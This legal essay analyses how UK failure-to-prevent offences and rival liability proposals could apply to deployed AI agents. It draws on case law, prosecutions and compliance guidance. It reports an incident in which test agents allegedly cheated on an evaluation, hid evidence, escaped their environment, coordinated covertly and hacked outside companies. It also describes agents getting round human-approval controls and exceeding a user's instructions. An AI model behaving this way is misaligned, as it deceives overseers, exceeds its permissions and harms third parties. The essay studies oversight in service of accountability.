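# What adequate oversight of deployed AI agents could mean under failure-to-prevent liability

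## How failure-to-prevent liability works and how it could reach AI agents

An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it commits a listed crime, such as fraud or bribery, and the organisation cannot prove that it had adequate measures to prevent that crime. The United Kingdom has three main offences of this kind, covering bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud. Each allows a defence based on the organisation's compliance programme, meaning the policies, controls, staff and reviews it uses to try to prevent and detect wrongdoing.

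Companies now give some of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent can mislead a customer or break into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. No court has yet ruled on what counts as adequate oversight of an AI agent, so lawyers have to infer the answer from rules written for human staff.

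A hypothetical large UK insurer uses an AI sales agent that takes 200,000 actions a month and makes a false statement about cover in 1 of every 10,000, or 20 a month. Under present law, whether the insurer has committed fraud or failed to prevent it depends on what some human knew and intended.

### Why ordinary corporate crime needs a guilty human

Most serious crimes have a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or dishonesty. A company has no mind, so courts need a rule for attributing a person's state of mind to it. In England and Wales, the general rule has long been the identification principle. The Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, explains in *Corporate criminal liability* that the principle counts only the state of mind of a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will", which in practice means a few directors and senior managers.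 This suits a small firm whose owner does everything, but in a large company the employee who lies to a customer may be many layers below anyone whose knowledge counts.

Federal law in the United States is broader. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a corporation is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. But Darryl Slabe points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that both systems start from a human actor with a guilty mind.

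Failure-to-prevent offences avoid part of this difficulty. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation is guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win it business or a business advantage, unless it had "adequate" procedures to prevent bribery. Under the Criminal Finances Act 2017, an organisation is guilty if a person acting for it criminally helps someone else to evade tax, unless it had "reasonable" prevention procedures. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes these offences as side-stepping the question of attribution altogether. The prosecution must still show that somebody committed the underlying crime, but not that any manager ordered it or knew of it.

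### The elements of section 199

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* creates the offence of failure to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, meaning those that met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures are those of the whole group. The headcount covers people under contracts of service, so software does not add to it. An insurer that replaced most of its staff with AI agents could still count as large based on its turnover and balance sheet total.

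The wrongdoer must be an associated person, meaning an employee, an agent, a subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation. Under the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the person must be acting in that capacity at the time of the fraud, but a written contract is unnecessary. Someone who provides services *to* the organisation, such as an outside lawyer or accountant, is not an associated person.

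That person must commit a base offence, here one of the frauds in Schedule 13 to the Act. For England and Wales, the list includes false accounting, fraudulent trading, and fraud by false representation. The last matters most for an AI agent that talks to customers. A person commits it by dishonestly making a statement they know is or might be untrue or misleading, intending a gain for someone or a loss (or risk of loss) to another. Prosecutors do not have to charge the individual, but if they don't, they must prove the base fraud to the criminal standard in the case against the organisation.

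The associated person must also intend to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients. Nobody has to actually benefit, and the intended benefit need not be the main motive. The Home Office gives the example of a salesperson who mis-sells to earn commission. Because the commission depends on the sale, a court can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company. An organisation is not liable for a fraud meant to benefit its clients if the organisation itself was the intended victim.

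If the prosecution proves all this, the organisation is guilty and faces a fine unless it proves the procedures defence. It must show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that when the fraud took place it had the prevention procedures that were reasonable to expect in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to expect none. Controls added after the fraud do not count towards the defence. The Home Office groups suitable procedures under six principles, but following them does not guarantee the defence. It also warns that a court will rarely accept the absence of any risk assessment.

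### Why an AI agent's own act falls outside the offence

Suppose the example insurer's AI agent tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it does not, and no employee knows. A prosecution under section 199 would have difficulty identifying an associated person. The definition covers only *persons*, and an AI system currently has no legal status, as Legal Cheek noted in *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), an article on a Law Commission discussion paper. The Act also uses the word "agent", but there it means a legal agent, typically someone with authority to make contracts for the organisation.

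A prosecutor might reply that the software plainly performs services on the insurer's behalf, and that section 199(9) requires courts to consider all the relevant circumstances. But that subsection concerns whether "a particular person" performs services, so it doesn't help decide whether software is a person.

Even if a court accepted the AI agent as an associated person, the prosecution would need a base fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty and knowledge. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the orthodox position that an AI agent lacks legal personhood and that the law does not recognise it as having a mind that could be guilty. Many agents produce written reasoning before they act, which can look like evidence of a plan. But a working group of Singapore lawyers cautioned that such text may not accurately represent how the system reached its decision. Their discussions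 appear in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The intention to benefit the insurer is also missing, because the Home Office would judge it from the position of the associated person at the time, and here that person would be an agent with no legally recognised mind.

The developer, the company that built the agent, is a legal person and could well be an associated person if it runs the sales agent on the insurer's behalf. But the same problem would remain, because someone at the developer would then have to be the dishonest one.

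The Law Commission has considered a similar case, in which a company lets an AI system send statements to investors and some of them are false. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Commission observed that criminal liability is difficult to establish if no human checked the statements, because then no employee knew they were false. Krook looked at crime more broadly, considering four actors in each of five scenarios, and found someone clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations. This count overstates the gap, because one of the four actors is always the AI agent itself, which could never have been liable. But there is still a gap in his basic case, in which a user gives a lawful instruction, the agent commits a crime to carry it out, and no human had the necessary intent.

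The insurer therefore never needs the procedures defence. A deployer (an organisation that puts an AI agent to work) that monitors carefully is in the same position as one that doesn't monitor at all, because there is no base fraud for which either could be liable.

### What the offence already catches

The position changes once a person adopts the agent's output as their own. The law firm WilmerHale gives an example in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026). A listed company uses generative AI to draft a market announcement before its half-year results. The draft says that a major project has become a profitable contract and estimates the profit, but nobody has signed the contract. The finance director knows that negotiations are continuing and that completion is highly likely but unconfirmed. The director approves the draft without qualification, hoping to lift the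 share price and assuming that any later complaint could be blamed on a system failure, and the negotiations then collapse.

All the elements can now be present, since the director is an employee who intends to benefit the company and the announcement is false. The Serious Fraud Office would assess dishonesty under the Supreme Court's test in *Ivey v Genting Casinos*, which depends on how ordinary decent people would regard the conduct, given what the director knew or believed. WilmerHale thinks the error's origin in an AI system would be "largely irrelevant", because the company released the statement as its own. Investigators would look at the prompts, whether the director had a chance to check the draft against the contract documents, and the company's training on the limits of AI. They would then examine the company's procedures: whether it had identified AI as a fraud risk in outward-facing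 statements, who approved those statements, and what checks it required before release.

Training is part of a procedures defence, but WilmerHale also expects it to weaken a director's claim to have trusted the system, since a trained director knows that an unchecked statement might be untrue. Stored prompts can also count for or against a defendant, because they can show careful use or a request for "a positive investor update".

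The scenario depends heavily on the director's knowledge. If the director had honestly believed the contract was signed, the director would not have committed fraud, and the company would have had no fraud to prevent.

On this reasoning, the example insurer's error rate could lead to a criminal case. A sales manager might learn from complaints that the agent is misdescribing flood cover, but leave it running because sales are up. A prosecutor could argue that the manager is now making false statements through the agent, knowing that they might be untrue and intending a gain. The insurer would then need its procedures defence. No court has tested the argument. If it is right, present law gives firms an awkward incentive not to monitor their agents, because monitoring produces the knowledge that a base fraud requires, while a firm that never checks may have no dishonest employee. A firm that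 monitors its agent and promptly corrects the errors it finds faces little risk.

The company in WilmerHale's scenario could also be guilty of the fraud itself, and the quality of its compliance framework would not protect it (Robert Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026). Since December 2023 a company has been liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended that rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026, and it covers companies of all sizes (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Most finance directors of listed companies would surely qualify.

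Slaughter and May expect prosecutors to use this route where senior people are involved, although nobody had brought a case under the 2023 version when they wrote. Failure-to-prevent offences will probably matter most for crimes by junior staff and outside parties. Section 250 does not close any gap in liability for AI agents, because it also requires a human to have committed the crime.

### The July 2026 incident and Slabe's proposal

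In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models internally with reduced safeguards, and according to Slabe, the agents were trying to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 took part in the attack. Both organisations and OpenAI published technical reports on 26 August, according to Emily Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

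According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

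Slabe argues that a person who did all this would have committed a series of crimes. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. The UK fraud offence would not have covered the attack. Besides the lack of a human offender, unauthorised access to computers is not on the Home Office's list of base frauds, and it is hard to see who intended the attack to benefit OpenAI.

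Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, published his proposal two days after the reports. He wants the US Congress to enact an offence modelled on section 199. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the defendant "developed and deployed" the system, where deployment includes internal use. It would not have to prove that the system had knowledge or intention. The defendant would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

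Slabe's proposal drops the associated person, the base fraud and the intended benefit that section 199 requires. It requires harm instead, so the offence can apply to an AI agent's own act. This is also the least developed part of the proposal, because Slabe does not say what kinds of harm would count or how high the threshold would be. A base offence limits a failure-to-prevent charge to conduct that is already criminal. Without one, the threshold has to separate a serious intrusion from the ordinary losses that businesses cause one another every day.

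He calls the result a negligence offence "with the onus of persuasion reversed", and a prosecution under it would publicly examine the company's safeguards. He expects few convictions and sees the offence's purpose as changing how companies behave before anything goes wrong.

### What would change for firms that only use agents

Read literally, "developed and deployed" covers OpenAI in July 2026 but not the example insurer, if the insurer bought its sales agent from someone else. Slabe may not have intended this distinction, since he is concerned with companies building the most advanced models. Changing "and" to "or" would cover every organisation that deploys an AI agent, and the consequences would go well beyond adding defendants.

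The relevant precautions would be different. The Singapore working group tried to identify what each party controls. Model developers choose the training data, run the safety tests and build in the general guardrails. A deployer knows the specific use and decides whether an agent is suitable for it. An insurer that deploys an agent, for example, cannot retrain the model, but it can restrict what the agent may say about cover, require a person to approve certain actions, and read samples of its conversations. A court judging a deployer's due diligence would presumably look at measures like these.

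The threshold would also matter more. OpenAI's case was one dramatic event, whereas a deployer is more likely to cause many small harms. If each of the insurer's 20 monthly false statements cost a customer £2,000, no single loss would interest a prosecutor, but the total would be £480,000 a year. Most deployers would have to worry about the statute only if it added such losses together.

The case for the reverse burden would also be weaker for a deployer. Slabe defends the burden by arguing that the onus "sits where the evidence sits, with the company". That is persuasive for a developer with its own test results and training records. A deployer holds its own logs and approvals but may know little about why the model behaved as it did. It would have to prove reasonable care partly from whatever the developer chose to disclose, so it would have good reason to negotiate for test results and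 audit rights before signing a contract.

### Rival rules

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the old doctrine instead of adding an offence. He calls his proposal, set out in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), a labor model of corporate liability for AI. As Slabe summarises it, when a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the firm's, much as an employee's does. The advantage is that this one change would bring AI systems' conduct under existing corporate criminal law. It would also cover deployers without special drafting, as long as they controlled the system and benefited from it.

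Slabe objects first that attribution ignores the company's precautions, so a careful firm is as guilty as a careless one. Second, prosecutors would still have to fit the AI system's conduct to the elements of a particular crime. Third, because the system has no state of mind, Diamantis would have courts infer one from patterns of injurious conduct, and those patterns may be difficult and expensive to prove. This last objection is stronger for a single break-in than for routine commercial use, where twenty false statements a month about the same policy would form a pattern that an insurer with decent records could hardly deny. The comparison with employees raises a further doubt. Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of controlling people who act for others, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented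 speed and scale.

Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability in tort, the civil law of wrongs. He compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals, where the keeper pays for any damage however careful it was. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and Slabe is sympathetic where the aim is compensation. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to find whatever precautions actually reduce harm, without a court having to decide which procedures were reasonable, though Slabe does not dwell on this advantage. But he argues that damages "only move money between two parties" and do not mark conduct as wrong, while a strict *criminal* offence would convict companies that had done everything right and deter useful work. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that under current law courts are unlikely to impose strict liability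 on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

Singapore's discussion paper of May 2026 compares the two approaches in more detail, though only for civil liability. Its test case is a personal assistant agent that hacks a cloud provider to get its user's details and book her a place in a popular class. She had told it to ask before taking sensitive actions, but she was asleep. Under a fault-based rule, the claimant must show who fell below the standard of care. Most of the working group thought that existing common law could handle many such cases, and the rule rewards those who take precautions. However, proof would be costly, it is unclear what level of safeguards is reasonable, and the hack might have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

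Under strict liability, victims would not have to argue about who was at fault, and developers might build narrower products. Some members of the group feared that it would keep firms out of the market by exposing them to open-ended claims, make users careless, and treat companies that had invested in safety the same as those that had not. Others argued that a company that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable should bear the loss, even if it behaved responsibly. The group discussed compromises, including caps on liability, strict liability only for high-risk uses, and presumptions that shift the burden of evidence. Presumptions are the closest of these to the failure-to-prevent model because liability still depends on fault, but the injured party has less to prove.

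California has taken a smaller step. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new liability, so claimants must still prove their case, and defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability. The law applies to deployers as well as developers, and it rules out the defence that WilmerHale's finance director was relying on.

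## What courts and prosecutors have accepted as adequate prevention

No UK court appears to have given a reasoned ruling on when a company's prevention procedures are good enough for the defence. The available evidence all concerns wrongdoing by people, and consists of government guidance, one jury verdict from 2018, settlements in which companies admitted that their procedures were inadequate, and the Serious Fraud Office's account of how it judges a compliance programme.

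### The Home Office's six principles

The six principles in the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, are top-level commitment, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication, and monitoring and review.

Top-level commitment involves more than a statement from the chief executive. Best practice includes deciding who approves the risk assessment, who tests the controls and who investigates suspected fraud. Senior managers should also set aside a budget and give the head of compliance direct access to the board or chief executive.

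For the risk assessment, the Home Office suggests listing the types of associated person and asking what opportunity and motive each would have to commit fraud, and how they might rationalise it. It also suggests asking whether emerging technologies such as AI create new opportunities for fraud. The procedures should be proportionate to the risks found, and people who did not write the prevention plan should test it. A regulated firm such as an insurer cannot assume that complying with existing regulations will count as having reasonable procedures.

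Due diligence means checking the people who act for the organisation and reviewing their contracts. Checks designed for a different type of risk may not be enough. Communication covers training and whistleblowing. The Home Office warns that a message from senior management achieves little if middle managers encourage junior staff to get round the procedures.

Monitoring and review includes detecting fraud, investigating it and measuring whether the controls work. Most large firms already look for fraud against themselves, but this offence concerns fraud meant to benefit them or their clients. An insurer's software for catching dishonest claims would probably never detect the insurer's own sales agent overstating what a policy covers.

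Some of these principles suit AI agents better than others. Motive and rationalisation describe people, and nobody can discipline software. But the principles remain useful for the staff around the agent, such as a sales manager whose bonus depends on how much the agent sells, or a complaints handler who notices the same error every week and needs somewhere to report it.

The Home Office says the guidance is not a safe harbour, because even strict compliance may be inadequate if an organisation has not addressed risks particular to its own business. A firm that departs from the suggested procedures may still persuade a court that its own were reasonable. An insurer would be in a weak position if it copied a standard programme for human sales staff and then gave much of the selling to an AI agent, because it would have left out the most unusual risk in its business.

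An organisation may sometimes decide that a risk needs no specific measures, but it should document the decision and the name and position of whoever authorised it. The defence would usually fail without a risk assessment, and it can also fail if a court decides that an old assessment was no longer fit for purpose. Organisations typically review their assessments every year or two, though the Home Office tells them to consider whether outside events should prompt an earlier review. A developer can replace the model behind an agent several times in two years, so a deployer would be unwise to rely on that timetable.

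### Control over the wrongdoer

Whether procedures are reasonable also depends on how much control the organisation has over the person who commits the fraud. Under the Home Office's approach, a court should consider "the level of control, proximity and supervision" the organisation can exercise over a particular person acting on its behalf. A company usually has more control over an employee than over an outsourced worker, but its contract should still impose appropriate controls on the outsourced worker. In a long supply chain, a company may control only its relationship with the firm it deals with directly, and can ask that firm to pass similar terms down the chain. A court may also expect different procedures for staff overseas, where local law can prevent a company from applying its UK rules.

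An AI agent would be at the high-control end of this scale. The example insurer can decide which systems its sales agent may open, keep a copy of every message it sends, and switch it off at any time. No employer has that much control over a salesperson. If greater control raises the standard, a court might expect a deployer to do more to prevent wrongdoing by its agent than by staff doing the same job. The Home Office does not draw this conclusion. Its rule concerns a "particular person", which an AI agent is not, so the argument works only by analogy.

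Present law offers a more direct route to a similar result. If the associated person is the sales manager who knowingly leaves a faulty agent running, the court would ask how well the insurer supervised the *manager*. The agent also makes the manager easier to supervise, because the complaints, the conversations and the settings the manager chose would all be on the insurer's systems. A prosecutor could reasonably ask why nobody else looked at them.

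The main counter-argument is that a company can control an agent's permissions without controlling its behaviour. The insurer can stop the agent from making payments, but it did not train the model and cannot guarantee that everything the agent says about flood cover will be true. In this respect, an agent may be harder to control than an employee, who can understand a warning and has a job to lose. Restrictions on access can also fail, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026.

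This objection limits what a court could fairly expect, but there is still a case for a higher standard. The insurer could still make the agent use approved wording when it describes cover. And the less a firm can predict an agent's behaviour, the harder it is to justify giving it wide permissions.

### R v Skansen Interiors

The first contested prosecution for failing to prevent bribery took place at Southwark Crown Court in February 2018. *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, describes it in detail. All three are lawyers at CMS, the firm that defended the company.

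Skansen Interiors refurbished offices, mainly in London, and had about 30 staff in a single open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts, together worth £6 million, after an invitation to tender from DTZ. The prosecution alleged that a DTZ project manager had passed Skansen useful information, or encouraged his colleagues to choose it, in connection with bribes involving Skansen's managing director.

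Skansen paid the project manager £10,000 in two payments, and a third payment of £29,000 was due when the work finished. The money went through a company that existed to receive it, and the invoices described site surveys, drawings and consultancy that nobody had provided. When someone questioned how the accounts team had allocated the invoices, senior managers involved in the scheme told the team to record them as overseas subsistence.

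A new chief executive arrived in January 2014. The managing director told him the payments were for genuine services, but the chief executive was concerned enough to start an internal investigation. He found that Skansen had no anti-bribery policy and introduced one. The managing director agreed to follow it, but a few days later he tried to make the £29,000 payment, which the company blocked.

Skansen dismissed the managing director and the commercial director, reported the matter to the National Crime Agency and the City of London Police, and helped investigators extensively, including by sharing its confidential legal advice. About 20 months later, the police invited the company to an interview under caution, and it was later charged.

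The managing director and the project manager pleaded guilty to bribery offences. Skansen argued that its procedures were adequate for a small, local business. It had long-standing policies that required honest dealing, including one on a laminated sheet on the office wall. Several people had to approve an invoice before payment, and the two contracts themselves prohibited bribery. The defence also said that staff did not need an elaborate policy to know that bribery was wrong, and that the company had stopped the largest payment.

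The prosecution pointed out that Skansen had kept few records of compliance work and had made nobody responsible for preventing bribery. The company could not show that staff had read its policies or been trained on them, and it had done nothing in response to the Bribery Act. The jury found the company guilty. Because Skansen was by then dormant and had no assets, the judge could only impose an absolute discharge, meaning a conviction without punishment. The prosecution defended spending public money on the case by saying that a conviction would "send a message" to the industry.

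Ashurst noted in *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* that English criminal juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so no judgment explains where Skansen's procedures fell short. The jurors may have wanted a specific anti-bribery policy, thought the invoice checks worthless, or found the company's evidence too weak to meet its burden of proof. The verdict also does not bind other courts.

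The Skansen case shows that a jury can reject general honesty policies and ordinary financial controls, even for a company with 30 staff. Qureshi and colleagues go further and suggest that small companies may need documented procedures aimed specifically at bribery. This is sensible advice, but the facts allow a narrower explanation. Skansen's managing director was involved in the bribery, and approvals offer little protection if the people at the top are involved and can tell the accounts team how to relabel a suspicious payment.

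The blocked payment is also weaker evidence than the defence claimed. Skansen stopped it only after a new chief executive had begun an investigation and introduced a new policy. The company had to defend its old procedures, under which it had already paid the project manager twice.

The example insurer could easily reproduce this weakness by having the sales manager configure the agent, review complaints about it and decide whether to pause it. The sales manager is the person who gains most from leaving the agent alone.

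### Cases since 2018

There seems to have been no later contested trial on the defence. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) has charged an insurance broker, United Insurance Brokers, with failing to prevent its intermediaries from bribing officials in Ecuador in return for reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. The SFO says in *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* that a contested trial would be its first on this offence before a jury. Coyle reported in *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* (2025) that the court has set the trial for June 2027.

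The first tax case is at a similar stage. HM Revenue and Customs brought it against Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, almost eight years after the offence came into force. The case concerns an alleged fraud involving research and development repayments. Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025) gives the trial date as 27 September 2027.

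There is even less evidence of what courts and prosecutors would accept as adequate fraud prevention. By August 2026, a year after the offence came into force, prosecutors had not used it in any publicised case, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026). The firm was not surprised, because large fraud investigations usually take years. In reply to a freedom of information request in 2026, the Serious Fraud Office refused to confirm or deny that it had opened any investigations into the offence.

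Even if the two trials in 2027 go ahead, they may end like Skansen's, with a verdict but no reasons. Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases* reports that ministers intend to keep their plans for judge-only trials in such cases. A judge sitting alone would normally explain the verdict, so a judge-only trial could eventually produce the first detailed ruling on what counts as reasonable prevention.

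In the meantime, deferred prosecution agreements offer more detail. In these agreements, the prosecutor suspends the charges while the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions, and a judge must approve the terms. The latest is with Ultra Electronics, a defence and aerospace group that had more than 4,000 staff at the time of the conduct. It concerns payments and consultancy agreements linked to public contracts in Oman and Algeria. Ultra must pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in investigation costs, and report on its compliance programme every year for three years, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*.

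Ultra accepted that it had lacked adequate procedures, so nobody argued the defence. When Mr Justice Hilliard approved the agreement in *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd* on 1 May 2026, he stressed that he had heard no evidence from any individual and made no findings of fact against any. The agreed account is still useful because Ultra, unlike Skansen, had several policies written to prevent bribery.

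According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Ultra had no formal process for assessing bribery risk, and its joint venture policies were generic and allowed little oversight of the employees working in the ventures. Staff were supposed to complete forms and get authorisation before submitting a bid, but could easily ignore or get round this requirement. The policies also wrongly classed some countries as low-risk, so Ultra did not carry out more extensive checks on its agents in Algeria. Ultra's efforts were not enough to reduce its overall culpability when the penalty was set.

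The classification error is especially relevant to AI agents. A firm that sorts its agents by risk might have excellent controls for those in the highest category, but these would not apply to a sales agent wrongly labelled as a low-risk information service.

Ultra's later reforms come closer to something a prosecutor has accepted. The Serious Fraud Office's *Statement of Facts* describes how Ultra replaced its entire board and senior management and appointed a new chief compliance officer with a direct line to the board. Ultra hired a law firm to review its compliance framework and carried out every recommendation. It audited its controls on payments, introduced annual training for all relevant employees, and required board approval to appoint intermediaries. It also took steps to end its old joint ventures and radically reduce its number of intermediaries.

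These measures helped persuade the prosecutor and the judge that an agreement was better than a trial. Nobody has tested whether they would satisfy the defence. Ultra added checks and also reduced the number of outsiders it had to supervise. A deployer could similarly withdraw AI agents that it has no realistic way of overseeing.

### How the Serious Fraud Office judges a programme

Before they bring a charge, prosecutors have to predict whether a defence would succeed. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme*, published in November 2025, describes how they do this. It also covers decisions on whether to prosecute, whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement, and what sentence to seek. The office assesses each programme in light of the organisation's circumstances, not against a fixed list of answers. It refers companies with US links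 to the US Department of Justice's guidance.

The defence depends on the procedures the company had at the time of the offence. When the office considers a deferred prosecution agreement, it also looks at the programme as it stood when the company reported the offence and as it stands when the two sides make the agreement. Fixing the sales agent after discovering a fraud could therefore still help the example insurer avoid prosecution.

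The office accepts that isolated compliance failures do not inevitably mean that a programme was ineffective or its procedures inadequate. It also asks whether the company had enough protection against people circumventing its controls, for example an approval process combined with a separate check, perhaps through periodic audits, that staff are obtaining the approvals. Ultra's authorisation forms show why the separate check matters. Clifford Chance's *Lessons for corporates from the SFO's latest deferred prosecution agreement* (2026) similarly advises companies to use testing, audits or sampling to demonstrate that staff follow approval steps consistently.

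The same reasoning probably applies to an approval step for an AI agent, where the agent must wait for a person before it acts. The insurer would need to check whether its reviewers were reading the requests or just clicking "approve", and whether the agent could get the same result by another route, such as putting a promise about cover in an email after a reviewer had removed it from a quotation. The Serious Fraud Office was writing about people who evade controls, but a control also fails if an agent evades it with no dishonest purpose.

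It is less clear what an "isolated" failure would mean for an agent. The example insurer's agent has a success rate of 99.99%, but a prosecutor would probably look at the number of false statements, which is 20 a month, or 240 a year. If most of them concern flood cover, they look like a single uncorrected fault. The insurer would have a better argument if the errors were scattered across many subjects and it had corrected each one promptly. Either way, it would need to know what the errors were, which it couldn't learn from the success rate alone.

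The Serious Fraud Office also intends to look beyond a company's documents at "conduct on the ground". It can interview staff, compel a company to produce information and question suspects. Investigators would probably compare a deployer's written policy on AI agents with the permissions the sales agent actually had and with what staff did when the agent made a mistake.

### Judging prevention after it has failed

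Procedures can be "adequate" even if they sometimes fail to prevent an offence. A company needs the procedures defence only when someone has already committed the base offence. If a bribe were enough to prove the procedures inadequate, the defence could never succeed and Parliament would have had no reason to include it.

Some lawyers feared that courts would treat "adequate", the word used in the Bribery Act, as a stricter standard than "reasonable", the word used in the later tax offence. The House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 thought that Parliament had not intended this. It recommended that the government's guidance make clear that "adequate" requires nothing more stringent than procedures that are reasonable in all the circumstances.

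Parliament used "reasonable" again in the fraud offence. The Serious Fraud Office notes the different wording but does not say that "adequate" is the harder test. The relevant offence for an AI agent that talks to customers would normally be fraud, so the insurer would be held to the more lenient standard of "reasonable".

Better wording may not change how people reason once they know something went wrong. After the Skansen verdict, Camilla de Silva, then a senior official at the Serious Fraud Office, spoke of the "high bar" for the defence. The Ashurst article quotes her as saying that having bespoke procedures matters less than "them actually working in the first place". That is a fair criticism of a policy nobody reads, but taken literally it would rule out any procedure that failed once.

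Italian courts have dealt more directly with the question of what counts as adequate prevention. Under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, a company can be liable for certain crimes committed in its interest or for its benefit. If a senior manager committed the crime, the company can escape liability by proving that it had adopted and effectively implemented a suitable compliance programme before the offence, with an independent body to supervise it. It must also prove that the body supervised properly and that the manager fraudulently evaded the programme.

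The leading case concerns Impregilo, a construction company whose chairman and chief executive faced allegations of giving the market false information in press releases. In 2022, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, upheld the company's acquittal. It held that the offence alone did not prove the company's compliance programme unsuitable. A judge must assess whether the programme, as it stood before the offence, was suitable for reducing the risk of that kind of crime. The court also rejected the idea that the supervisory body should have approved every act of top managers in advance.

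Impregilo shows that a court can apply this kind of defence without treating the offence itself as proof that prevention was inadequate. It has no authority in the UK, and the Italian test is different. In Italy, the company must prove, among other things, that its controls were fraudulently evaded, so a manager's deceit can help its case. In the UK, the Serious Fraud Office would ask why the controls had not been harder to evade. A UK company could still use the Italian court's method, because the section 199 defence also depends on the procedures in place at the time of the fraud.

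Judging the example insurer only on what it knew beforehand may not help it much. Under section 199, a court would consider whether the insurer had reasonable procedures to prevent a manager from knowingly leaving a faulty agent in use. Under an offence like the one Slabe proposes, the court would consider whether the insurer took reasonable precautions against the agent's own errors. If the insurer had measured the agent's error rate before launch, it would have expected about 20 false statements a month and could hardly call them a surprise. It would have to explain why that rate was acceptable, what reducing it would have cost, and what it had arranged to do for the customers it knew the agent would mislead.

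## Other legal duties to supervise and how demanding they are

Courts have said little about the UK defence, so it helps to look at older standards that judges and regulators have applied many times. Delaware company law, US securities regulation and British workplace safety law all impose duties to oversee the conduct of others. US federal prosecutors and sentencing judges impose no such duty, but they may treat a company more leniently if it had an effective compliance programme. None of these standards defines "reasonable" fraud prevention for a UK court. Nearly all the cases concern supervising people, so applying them to AI agents is mostly inference.

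### Delaware directors must make an honest effort

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts can hold directors personally liable for failing to oversee their company. This duty is named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Since *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a shareholder suing on the company's behalf has had to prove either that the directors completely failed to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million because its employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. The claim against the directors failed because they had put considerable resources into compliance.

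Few of these claims get past the early stages. Before suing, the shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the case itself, or give specific reasons why the directors could not consider the request impartially. Most decisions concern this early stage, when the court assumes that the shareholder's specific factual allegations are true, so a claim that survives must still be proved. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers, tried in July 2025, was perhaps the first *Caremark* claim involving a public company director to go to trial. The parties settled on the second day.

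The most demanding version of the duty comes from *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people and was traced to the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received five positive tests for the bacteria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board did not discuss the problem until the company had begun recalling products. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned outside audits and underwent regular government inspections. Chief Justice Strine (2019) held that this showed only that management was following standard rules "in a nominal way". The board had no food safety committee, no regular date for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

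*Marchand* requires directors to try to set up a reasonable system for bringing a company's most important safety and legal risks to the board. Later judges call these risks "mission critical". Directors have wide discretion over the system's design, and Strine said the court was not judging in hindsight how well such a system worked.

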